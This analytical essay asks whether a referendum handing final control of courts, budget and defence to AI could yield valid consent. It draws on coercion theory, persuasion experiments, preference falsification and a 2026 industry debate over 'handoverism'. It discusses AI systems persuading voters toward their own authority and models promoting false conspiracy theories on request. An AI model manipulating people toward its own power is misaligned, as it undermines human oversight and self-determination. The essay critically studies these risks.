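# Manufactured consent in peaceful AI handovers: persuasion, dependence and economic pressure

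## What a peaceful handover is and what valid agreement requires

A peaceful handover is a transfer of final decision-making power over major institutions from humans to AI systems, without open force. These institutions steer a society, and include the treasury, the courts and the armed forces. In *The AI Debate About Human Sovereignty*, Marshall (2026) writes that the world is nearing a point at which key decisions could pass from people to machines. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an idea she encountered among people who build AI in San Francisco, in which humanity survives in comfort but no longer chooses its own direction. She finds it hard to see how this would involve the consent of most people.

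In a peaceful handover, the people who hold power give it up to AI systems, whereas in a violent takeover the systems seize it from people who want to keep it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, contrasts Skynet, the murderous computer network of the *Terminator* films, with a transfer that happens "gently, and by choice". The choice may not be a real one, because a transfer without open force counts as a handover whether people agreed freely, were tricked or gave in from exhaustion.

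Giving a task to an AI system is not yet a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, points out that the AI coding agent he uses, a program that writes software on his behalf, already holds some decision-making power. But he can stop the program and throw its work away. The same goes for a finance ministry that lets an AI system draft the budget, as long as parliament can reject the draft. The important word in the definition is "final": a handover has happened when no human office can overrule the system or remove it. (There are cases in between, such as a parliament that may reject the draft by law but has no staff left who could write another.)

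*Handoverism*, a label that spread in late 2026, is the view that humanity should, or inevitably will, make such a transfer. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines it more narrowly, as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future. Many people given the label reject it, including Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who did so when AI leaders argued over the idea in November 2026. Teslo discusses an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander that lists several versions of the view. In the one she thinks he favours, people first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned (roughly, that it has the goals they want it to have) and then ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

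Successionism is a view about whether replacement would be good. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes a definition from the news site Vox, which says successionists see AI as humanity's rightful heir and would hand over the world even if humans then died out. Torres thinks the label hides a larger group of people who also want something posthuman to replace our species, but want it to be a transformed version of themselves. A person can favour a handover without being a successionist. For example, someone who cares only about human welfare might think an AI would look after it better than parliaments do. A successionist might also think replacement would be good but hold that nobody may bring it about without asking.

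Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in many small steps. Nobody has to plan it or seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasts it with the abrupt takeovers that most accounts of AI risk describe.

Suppose a country holds a referendum on giving an AI system the final say over the budget, the courts and defence. No soldiers stand at the polling stations, the count is honest, and 70% vote yes. The country has agreed, in the everyday sense of the word.

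### The conditions of valid consent

Consent is valid when it changes what others may do. Outside an emergency, for example, surgery is an assault unless the patient has given valid consent. Accounts of valid consent differ in detail, but most require competence, information, voluntariness and a definite scope. They also require anyone who consents on behalf of others to have the authority to do so.

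Competence is the ability to understand the matter and weigh it. A man who sells his car an hour after waking from a general anaesthetic has signed a contract he could not follow. The voters' limited understanding of AI probably does not invalidate the referendum by itself. Hardly any of them can judge how an AI system will behave over fifty years, but hardly any can judge a trade treaty either, and democracies put treaties to the vote.

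Information is a more serious worry. A competent house buyer may still lack the one fact that would have changed her mind, for example if the seller painted over the damp just before the viewing. People also need to know more when the stakes are higher, which is why a surgeon has to explain more than a barber does. In the referendum, it matters what voters heard about the system's failures, and from whom. Nobody may have had the information they needed. If even the developers cannot tell whether the system will stay reliable, people who vote yes are consenting at most to a gamble, and only if they know it is one.

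Consent isn't voluntary when a garage owner tells a customer that he will keep her car until she signs for repairs she never ordered. Kiener explains in *Coercion* that coercing a patient into a medical procedure makes the patient's consent invalid. Not every threat invalidates consent, though. Kiener's example is a threat to break someone's windows unless they consent to something. The threat is wrongful, but the consent may still be valid because the victim may have other ways to escape the threat or can claim compensation afterwards.

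Consent also has a scope. A woman who gives her neighbour a key so that he can water her plants has not agreed to let him hold a party in her flat, even though he got the key honestly. The ballot paper in the referendum listed the budget, the courts and defence. If the system later takes over the schools because they cost money, it is doing something nobody voted for. The same reasoning would let it take over nearly everything a state does, since nearly all of it costs money.

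Lastly, people can give away only what is theirs. One of three sisters who have inherited a house cannot sell it without the agreement of the other two. A parent may consent to a child's vaccination but not to the sale of the child's kidney. A voter who says yes in the referendum agrees for herself and also for everybody who said no.

### Threats, offers and the choice of baseline

Voluntariness is hard to judge because a proposal can leave someone very little choice and still be fair. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or from a company that sells a life-saving drug.

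Most recent work on the difference starts from an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. On his account, slightly simplified, P coerces Q into not doing A when the following things are all true:

- P aims to keep Q from doing A.
- P tells Q that, if Q does A, P will bring about some consequence that makes doing A less desirable to Q than not doing it.
- Q finds this credible.
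- Q does not do A, and part of Q's reason is to make that consequence less likely.

But an ordinary sale fits much of this description. A travel agent who provides a holiday only for payment also attaches an unwelcome consequence (no holiday) to a choice (keeping one's money). To tell threats from offers, Nozick took the outcome of the proposal that the recipient likes less and compared it with a *baseline*, the situation that counts as normal for the recipient. For the robber's victim, that outcome is being injured if she keeps her purse. People who keep their purses normally come to no harm, so the robber would make her worse off than normal, and he has made a threat. For the agent's customer, the outcome is having no holiday if he keeps his money, which is the normal situation, so the agent has made an offer.

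Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on what "normal" means. Nozick's phrase was the "normal or natural or expected course of events", which can refer to what usually happens or to what ought to happen. He gave an example in which these two readings lead to different conclusions. A slave owner beats his slave every morning for no reason. One day he says that he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave does A. Relative to the expected baseline, this is an offer, because a slave who refuses gets the beating he would have had anyway, but it is a threat relative to the moral baseline, on which nobody beats or owns him.

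*Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* discusses another of Nozick's cases, which reverses the verdicts. A drug supplier usually sells an addict a dose for $20, but today he demands that the addict also perform some disagreeable task. By the expected baseline, the proposal is a threat, because the addict expects his dose for $20. But suppose the supplier morally should not be selling the drug at all. A refusal to sell would then leave the addict where he ought to be, so by the moral baseline the proposal is an offer.

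Nozick thought that both men face threats. When the baselines diverge, he used the one the recipient prefers, which is the moral baseline for the slave and the usual one for the addict. Michael Gorr asked why preference should matter only then, and proposed using it in every case. That seems to go too far. Customers would prefer free electricity, so a power company that cuts off people who do not pay would count as coercing them. Harry Frankfurt objected to the expected baseline. In his example, reported in the ethics handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant raises his prices. His customers are worse off than before, but he has only made them a worse offer.

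Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book is still the usual starting point on the subject, chose the moral baseline. On his test, a proposal coerces someone if refusing it would leave her worse off than she ought to be, usually because carrying it out would violate her rights, and if she has no reasonable choice but to give in. This test works well for the garage owner, but it requires us to settle what people are owed before we can say whether anyone has threatened them. Critics also object, as Kiener notes, that a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" surely coerces, although the threat is legitimate.

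Some philosophers hold that offers can coerce too. David Zimmerman held that an offer coerces when the person making it actively keeps the other from something better, like an employer who offers a badly paid job and stops the worker from looking elsewhere. In Joel Feinberg's example, a millionaire will pay for a child's life-saving treatment only if the child's mother sleeps with him. Feinberg held that the millionaire coerces her even if he did nothing to cause her situation or to keep her from something better.

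These disagreements matter for the referendum. Suppose the company behind the AI system has run the country's power grid for ten years and announces before the vote that it will stop if people vote no. By the expected baseline this is a threat, since people are used to having electricity. By the moral baseline it depends on what the company owes them. If its contract has run out and it owes them nothing, it is offering to keep running the grid in return for a yes vote. If it owes them two years' notice, it is threatening them by either baseline. The yes vote could be 70% in both cases, so the result alone wouldn't show whether voters had been threatened.

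### When a whole people agrees

A patient who consents to an operation bears the result herself, but a referendum on handing power to an AI system also binds people who did not agree. If 60% of adults vote and 70% of them vote yes, 42% of adults have agreed to the handover. The system will also govern the adults who voted no or did not vote, and children, who could not vote.

John Locke gave the classic defence of majority rule in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He argued that each person must agree for himself to join a political society but is then bound by the majority, because a large body that waited for unanimity could hardly ever act. He also argued that people cannot be supposed to have meant to give anyone absolute, arbitrary power over their persons and estates, since doing so would disarm them and arm their ruler against them. Someone who accepts majority rule has accepted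 that he will lose some votes on taxes, but it is much less clear that he has accepted a vote that hands over the courts, army and budget with no way for anyone to take them back.

In *The Tale of the Slave*, Nozick (1974) asks the reader to imagine being the slave of a brutal master, and then improves the slave's position in nine steps. The master becomes kinder and beats the slave only for breaking his rules. Later he lets his ten thousand slaves, except the reader, make decisions by vote, and in the last step the reader gets a vote too. Nozick asks at which step this stopped being the tale of a slave. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), the moral is that having a say does not help when only the majority's decision carries weight.

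Taken in full, the argument condemns every democracy, a conclusion most people won't accept. The usual reply is that outvoted citizens keep protections the slave never had, such as rights that courts will enforce against the majority and another election in a few years. This reply is good for ordinary votes but weaker for the referendum, because a yes vote gives away the courts, among other things, and no later election can take them back.

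Perhaps the 30% agreed in another way, by staying in the country. Locke held that anyone who enjoys any part of a government's territory, even just by travelling freely on its highways, gives *tacit consent* to its laws, meaning agreement shown by conduct rather than stated. David Hume replied in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave his country. Hume compared Locke's view to claiming that a man consents to a captain's rule by staying on board, even though he was carried onto the ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean to his death.

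Hume's reply does not rule out tacit consent altogether. A diner who orders a meal without mentioning money has agreed to pay for it, but could have read the menu in the window and walked on. Silence seems to count as agreement when people know that others will understand it that way and can easily refuse. The outvoted minority can refuse only by emigrating, and they may have nowhere to go if the neighbouring countries have handed over power too.

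So an honest 70% yes vote shows that, on one day, most of the people who voted preferred yes to no. It does not show what they expected to happen after a no, or whether somebody had arranged for that outcome to be bad. It also does not show what they knew about the system, how far they thought its powers would reach, or whether they believed they could vote again if it went wrong.

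## Persuasion by AI systems

The American journalist Walter Lippmann, who had written propaganda leaflets for the US Army during the First World War, wrote about the "manufacture of consent" in *Public Opinion* (1922). He believed that people know most of public life only through simplified pictures that others give them, so whoever supplies the pictures can do much to produce agreement. He thought this was a very old art that psychology and modern communications had greatly improved. Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky adapted the phrase for the title of *Manufacturing Consent* (1988), their attack on the American news media. They argued that newspapers and broadcasters favour governments and large companies without any censor telling them to, because they have rich owners, depend on advertising and get much of their news from officials.

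Unlike a newspaper, which prints the same article for everybody, a chatbot can reply within a second to someone who disagrees, and can do so for millions of people at once. An AI system that argues for a handover may also have more to gain than a newspaper that backs a party, because it is arguing that it, or something like it, should govern. Its maker would probably gain too.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

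*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers registered their plans before collecting data, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. The persuader was either a person or a commercial AI model such as Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, and the researchers did not tell participants which it was. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes.

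The human persuaders had plenty of help. The debaters chose the policies themselves, got about eight hours of paid time to research them, and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The AI systems still moved people further than any group of humans did:

| Persuaders | Rise in agreement compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 points |
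| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 points |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI systems | about 13 points |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but the improvement in their results was too small to distinguish from chance.

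The AI systems seem to have won through speed and quantity. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all the human and AI groups, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people moved than the number of accurate claims.

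In the fourth experiment, which tested whether people would donate money, participants received a £1 bonus, talked with either an AI or one of 18 canvassers, and could then give any part of the bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The June 2026 version of the paper gave the ratio as "nearly 3x", which a later version, retitled *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, corrects. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on what people do as well as on what they think.

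Most of the change in attitudes did not last. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants in the first three experiments to rate the policies again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among those who responded, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. But the effect takes time to fade. In an earlier study by Hackenburg's group, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of it remained after a month.

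### Open and hidden persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested whether a chatbot can change people's minds without their noticing. They divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third did too, but then had a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

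Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Hiding the purpose of a conversation makes it more persuasive, other things being equal. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy. Without any label, the chatbot moved people by 12.6 points out of 100. A prominent label saying that it was AI made no real difference (13.1 points), probably because nearly everybody already knew. A third group also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to conceal its goal, and moved by only 6.3 points.

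The hidden chatbot probably failed because it had few chances to argue for the policy, not because it was hidden. People ask chatbots about recipes, emails and homework, and an economic policy rarely comes up. When it does, the chatbot has to fit its case into the answer to some other question, whereas the open conversation was entirely about the policy. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a chatbot that makes only a few claims a week will have little effect. Timing may also have contributed, since the open conversation came at the end and its effect had less time to fade.

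For the same reason, a slight political slant in a chatbot's ordinary answers may have little effect. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models persuaded people when told to argue for a side, but had no detectable effect when they answered as usual.

### Getting people to listen

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Experiments pay people to receive the message. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, thinks that getting people's attention is the hard part, and reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues that includes the cost of doing so. By that estimate, AI persuasion is cheaper than traditional campaigning, but not drastically, at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter compared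 with $100.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the effects found in the experiments are almost entirely absent from real politics. His main example is the US midterm elections of November 2026, for which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90% of this spending, lost heavily, and did worse than the polls predicted. When one campaign used chatbots to text voters, 1.7% replied. He adds that the first five foreign influence operations OpenAI reported, all of which used its models, reached hardly any real audience.

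The election result is weak evidence, because many other things influence voters and an advertisement differs from a conversation. The reply rate is stronger evidence. If a campaign texted a million voters and 1.7% replied, support among the million would rise by less than 0.4 percentage points, even if every conversation worked as well as the open one in the experiment by Velez and colleagues, which moved answers by 21 points. Other evidence also suggests that people are reluctant to have these conversations. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026), summarizing a feature in the journal *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

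A referendum on a handover might be different. The campaign's chatbots had to get a stranger's attention, and the hidden chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up. In the weeks before such a vote, the subject would come up all the time, and many people would start the open conversation themselves by asking the chatbot they already use how they should vote. If a fifth of voters did this and each moved as far as the participants did, the total would shift by about four points, enough to turn 48% into 52%.

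### False claims and the effect of a truthfulness rule

If people are persuaded by the number of claims, it matters whether the claims have to be true. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated its truth from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI that the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Nearly all of the theories were false.

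The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a conspiracy theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The ordinary version, with safeguards, was about as persuasive as the altered one in both directions. One participant rated their belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour at 49 before the conversation, 99 after it, and 10 after a second AI conversation corrected the false claims.

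Participants did not seem to notice anything wrong. When the AI argued for the conspiracy theory, they rated its arguments as stronger and said it told them more that was new to them.

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by 4.6 points, about a third of the earlier effect, while arguing against still lowered it by 11.0. In about 15% of the conversations, the model did not argue for the theory, and often it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory.

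The remaining 4.6 points are a reminder that true statements can mislead. An AI system arguing for a handover could accurately list every parliamentary scandal of the last fifty years without mentioning its own mistakes. A truthfulness rule is also less useful for forecasts, because a fact-checker cannot establish that an AI system will govern well in 2070 in the way they can establish that aircraft are not spraying mind-controlling chemicals.

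The fourth experiment tested four leading models of the time. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, so belief fell by 14 points. Whether a model will mislead people on request therefore depends a good deal on how its developer built it.

*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that a modest effort to teach people about AI gives them some protection. Corrections from Costello and colleagues worked even better, leaving people believing the theories less than they had at the start. But the researchers knew exactly which claims were false and corrected them within minutes.

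### Whether models help AI agents to gain power

A campaign for a handover would probably use AI models to write its material, and the models might refuse. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on 576 requests for help with shifting power. The models refused 3.1% of requests when the user would gain power at nobody's expense, and 14.5% when somebody else would lose power without the user gaining any. They refused 23.6% when the user would take power from somebody else, and 41.3% when the user wanted to take it from a whole society.

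The researchers then rewrote the requests so that the user said it was an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. The odds of a refusal roughly doubled for all three kinds of request, but rose only by a factor of 1.4 for control requests that had nothing to do with power. So the models refuse AI agents more often in general, and the increase is larger when power is at stake.

This is mildly reassuring, but doubling the odds of refusal would raise a refusal rate of 24% only to about 39%, so models would still help in most cases. The increase was also largest when the agent wanted to take power from an individual, whereas a handover takes power from a society. And the agents in the test identified themselves as AI agents. If a human campaigner asked for a leaflet in favour of AI government, a model might treat the request as ordinary politics.

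*PowerBench* measures whether models will help, not whether people would be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues tested persuasion on British policies and a charity, and Costello and colleagues tested it on conspiracy theories, so their results apply to arguments for AI authority only by analogy. There is some reason to expect a large effect. The AI's lead over human persuaders was greater among people who knew less about the policy and among those who initially disagreed with it, and most people know little about AI government and would probably oppose it at first. However, an AI system arguing for its own authority has an obvious interest in the outcome, and people who can see what a chatbot is trying to do change their views only about half as much.

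### When persuasion invalidates consent

Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. Some philosophers define manipulation more broadly. Robert Noggle says a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards they ought to meet. A car salesman who tells no lies but makes a customer feel guilty about wasting his afternoon is still manipulating the customer, because guilt is not a reason to buy a car.

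Consent can fail without manipulation, for example if voters rely on a developer's honest mistake about how reliable its system is. Manipulation also doesn't always invalidate consent. Someone who lends his lawnmower to a neighbour who flatters him has still consented, especially if he would have lent it anyway.

In a vote, the number of people the manipulation swayed also matters. Suppose that deception had turned five voters in every hundred from no to yes in the imagined referendum, where 70% voted yes. Without the deception, 65% would have voted yes and yes would still have won, though the deceived voters would have a complaint. If only 52% had voted yes, the same deception would have changed the outcome.

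An adviser's interest in the outcome raises a different problem. A surgeon who earns a fee for each operation may still give good advice, but the fee gives the patient a reason to check it. A patient who knows about the fee and can ask another surgeon consents validly. People may not see a reason to check a chatbot's advice. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) describes research in which people resisted chatbots less than human sources because they thought chatbots were less biased and less intent on persuading them.

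In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, about half of the chatbot's effect depended on people not knowing its purpose. Some people who knew it may have discounted sound arguments just because they came from the chatbot. Even so, if someone would withdraw her agreement on learning what her adviser wanted, that agreement is a poor basis for giving the adviser power. (The legal tests for this kind of influence include one for "overpersuasion".) A second opinion from another chatbot may not help much if the company behind it would also gain from a handover.

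People also need a real chance to hear the other side. An AI that makes 37 factual claims in 14 minutes makes one about every 23 seconds. Nobody can inspect claims at that speed, even though the exchange looks like rational persuasion because each claim is a reason. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues evidently couldn't, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that it had lied to them.

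People may not try to argue with an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which every participant talked with an AI, but some thought it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. Other researchers have found that it makes no difference whether people think they are talking to an AI or a person, so the question is not settled. Users who have grown attached to a chatbot might argue even less.

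Giving both sides of the referendum equally good AI systems would partly fix this. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that supply the systems could then favour one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a vote on a handover, those companies would have a stake in the result.

An advocate of a handover might reply that the best kind of consent comes from being convinced by good arguments. People vote out of habit, party loyalty, or dislike of how a candidate looks. If an AI system instead gives them good reasons and they agree, it seems perverse to object that it argued too well. This reply has a lot of merit. A patient is better placed to consent once her doctor has talked her out of an unfounded fear of anaesthetics.

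But the reply only works if the arguments are good, and people can find bad arguments convincing. In the first experiment by Costello and colleagues, the same model moved people about as far towards a false theory as away from it. When that happens, what people end up believing depends on which side somebody told the model to take. If the voters who said yes would have said no after an equally long conversation with a model that argued for no, their agreement is little evidence that a handover is a good idea. It would be better evidence if the system could convince people only when it had a good case. The truthful version of GPT-4o partly met this condition, moving people 4.6 points towards the false theories and 11.0 points away from them.

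If the arguments are good, the system's interest is publicly known and the other side has had a fair hearing, persuasion is no reason to call the agreement invalid. But the agreement may not last. In the experiments on British policies, most of the persuasive effect had faded after ten months. This does not show that the arguments were bad, since people forget good arguments too. But because no later election could undo the handover, it would make sense to ask people at least twice, perhaps a year apart, before acting on the answer.

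## Agreement that comes from believing a handover is inevitable

People sometimes go along with something they don't want because they expect it to happen anyway. A shopkeeper who hates the plan for a bypass stops going to the public meetings once he hears the council has signed the contracts. The council hears no more objections from him, although nobody has persuaded him that the bypass is a good idea.

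Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at the AI company OpenAI and a former White House adviser, thinks much of the AI industry is in the shopkeeper's position. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he described a "silent consensus" that AI will inevitably replace humans as the driving force of society and increasingly run its companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that it was a consensus "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it good, and that he despised it. In November he turned the lecture into an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (2026), which OpenAI published with a note that the views are his own.

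Teslo met an employee of a large AI company who fits the description. His work helps to bring about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), which he thought nobody could now stop. He told her that permanent rule by an AI was not the outcome he preferred, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived.

### How opposition stays hidden

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 how a group can act in ways that hardly reflect what its members want. In his model, each person has a *threshold*, the number of others who must act before that person does.

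Suppose a government tells an office of 100 officials to hand their decision-making powers to an AI system. All of them privately oppose this, but each will refuse openly only after a certain number of others have. This threshold is different for each official, running from 0 to 99. The official with threshold 0 refuses first, which leads the official with threshold 1 to refuse, then the official with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have refused.

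If the official with threshold 1 had threshold 2 instead, the official with threshold 0 would still refuse, but the other 99 would comply. Each of them needs to see at least two refusals before refusing, and would see only one.

Let F(x) be the number of people whose threshold is x or lower. If r people are refusing today, F(r) will refuse tomorrow, and the number stops changing when F(r) = r. In the original office F(r) = r + 1 for every r from 0 to 99, so refusals grow by one a day until they reach 100. In the altered office F(0) = 1 and F(1) = 1, so refusals stop at one. The alteration raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51.

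A visitor would probably conclude that everyone in one office opposed the plan and that everyone in the other was content with it, except for one crank. Granovetter, whose example was a riot, made the same point about how newspapers would describe two nearly identical crowds.

The economist Timur Kuran studied why people have such thresholds. He used the term *preference falsification* for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. On his account, a person who dislikes a regime weighs the risks of saying so, such as losing a job, against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore their effect on the outcome, because one voice will hardly change it. As more people speak up, speaking becomes safer, and at some point it is easier than pretending. Kuran used this to explain why the revolutions of 1989 in eastern Europe surprised almost everyone. In a survey he cites, 76% of East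 Germans said afterwards that their country's revolution had taken them completely by surprise.

Believing that a handover is inevitable can raise people's thresholds for refusing, even if they fear nobody. An official who would gladly lose her job to stop the handover may be unwilling to lose it for nothing, so she waits until enough others have refused that refusing might stop the handover.

People can also misjudge what others think. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found in 2020 that most young married men they surveyed in Saudi Arabia thought women should be free to work outside the home, but underestimated how many other men agreed. About a third of the men who were told the true figure signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with about a quarter of those who weren't told.

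Nobody has measured thresholds in the AI industry, and silence there could also mean approval or indifference. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports a handover, and that support is even more common inside the AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, and the estimate is an impression rather than a survey result. If it is roughly right, most of the safety community does not support what Ball says the industry expects. Teslo also said that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. People waiting for others to move first would feel the same way.

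### The dispute of autumn 2026

Within weeks of Ball's lecture, people were arguing publicly about the silent consensus. Teslo's essay appeared on 11 November, and on 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley brought the word "handoverism" to a larger audience, as Parekh recounts. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, had said earlier that month that curing cancer in exchange for giving up all control over the future was "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

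*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, cited unnamed sources who said that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. It also quoted Dario Amodei, who had said in February of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In a 2024 essay, he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources. In his favour, the article noted that he had said people will often want to stay in charge even where they make worse decisions, and that Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight.

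Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea", as Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes Amodei's argument that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared the question with old debates about autocracy, arguing that a central authority might decide more efficiently but that this would not justify giving up self-determination. He also distinguished governing a society from completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, where he thinks more automation is often desirable.

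The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction is consistent with the February remark, since a person can want software to brake a car without wanting it to write the traffic laws. It is harder to reconcile with the economy in the essay, because deciding who gets what is a large part of governing. But he had presented that economy as only one possibility, and said that AI systems might base the distribution on human values.

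Williams does not believe the denial. He thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that Amodei supports a handover, and says other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Mowshowitz, who opposes a handover, found that the denial matched what Amodei has consistently said in public. He also reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, has disavowed the silent consensus.

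Nearly everyone in this dispute had a commercial interest in it. Wang, Altman and Ball work for Anthropic's competitors, and Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, also a competitor, agreed with him about the slogans. Amodei had an interest too, because Anthropic had gone public the week before. According to Mills, some AI leaders privately worry that talk of turning decisions over to AI feeds a public backlash. That gives any executive a reason to deny supporting a handover, even if they do support one. Preference falsification can therefore hide support as well as opposition, depending on the audience.

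Mowshowitz's own argument is harder to dismiss as marketing. He thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, every alternative to a handover he has heard of is either worse or too unstable to last. He says most AI companies know that people do not want a handover but have no better plan. He discusses a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak for humans to stay in control by monitoring AI systems and keeping the trustworthy ones ahead of the rest. Even Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. His proposal needs a limit on the speed of progress, and he does not know how to set it.

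The employee Teslo met believed that nobody can stop superintelligence and that people will not stay in charge once it exists. Mowshowitz largely shares the second belief, so he sees a handover as likely if people build superintelligence, but he treats building it as a choice.

### What the public wants

Pollsters have mostly asked about human control in general. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten American adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Asked about the speed of AI development, 64% chose "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow".

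The question about control let respondents call several goals very important, so they didn't have to choose between them, and about as many gave that rating to protecting workers as to control. *Americans want to feel in control of AI*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank where Ball used to work, describes a question that made voters choose whether they worried more about AI disrupting the economy or about AI falling out of human control. They leaned towards the economy. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) presented most of its policy options alongside the strongest objection to each, and found that support for oversight persisted when the framing changed.

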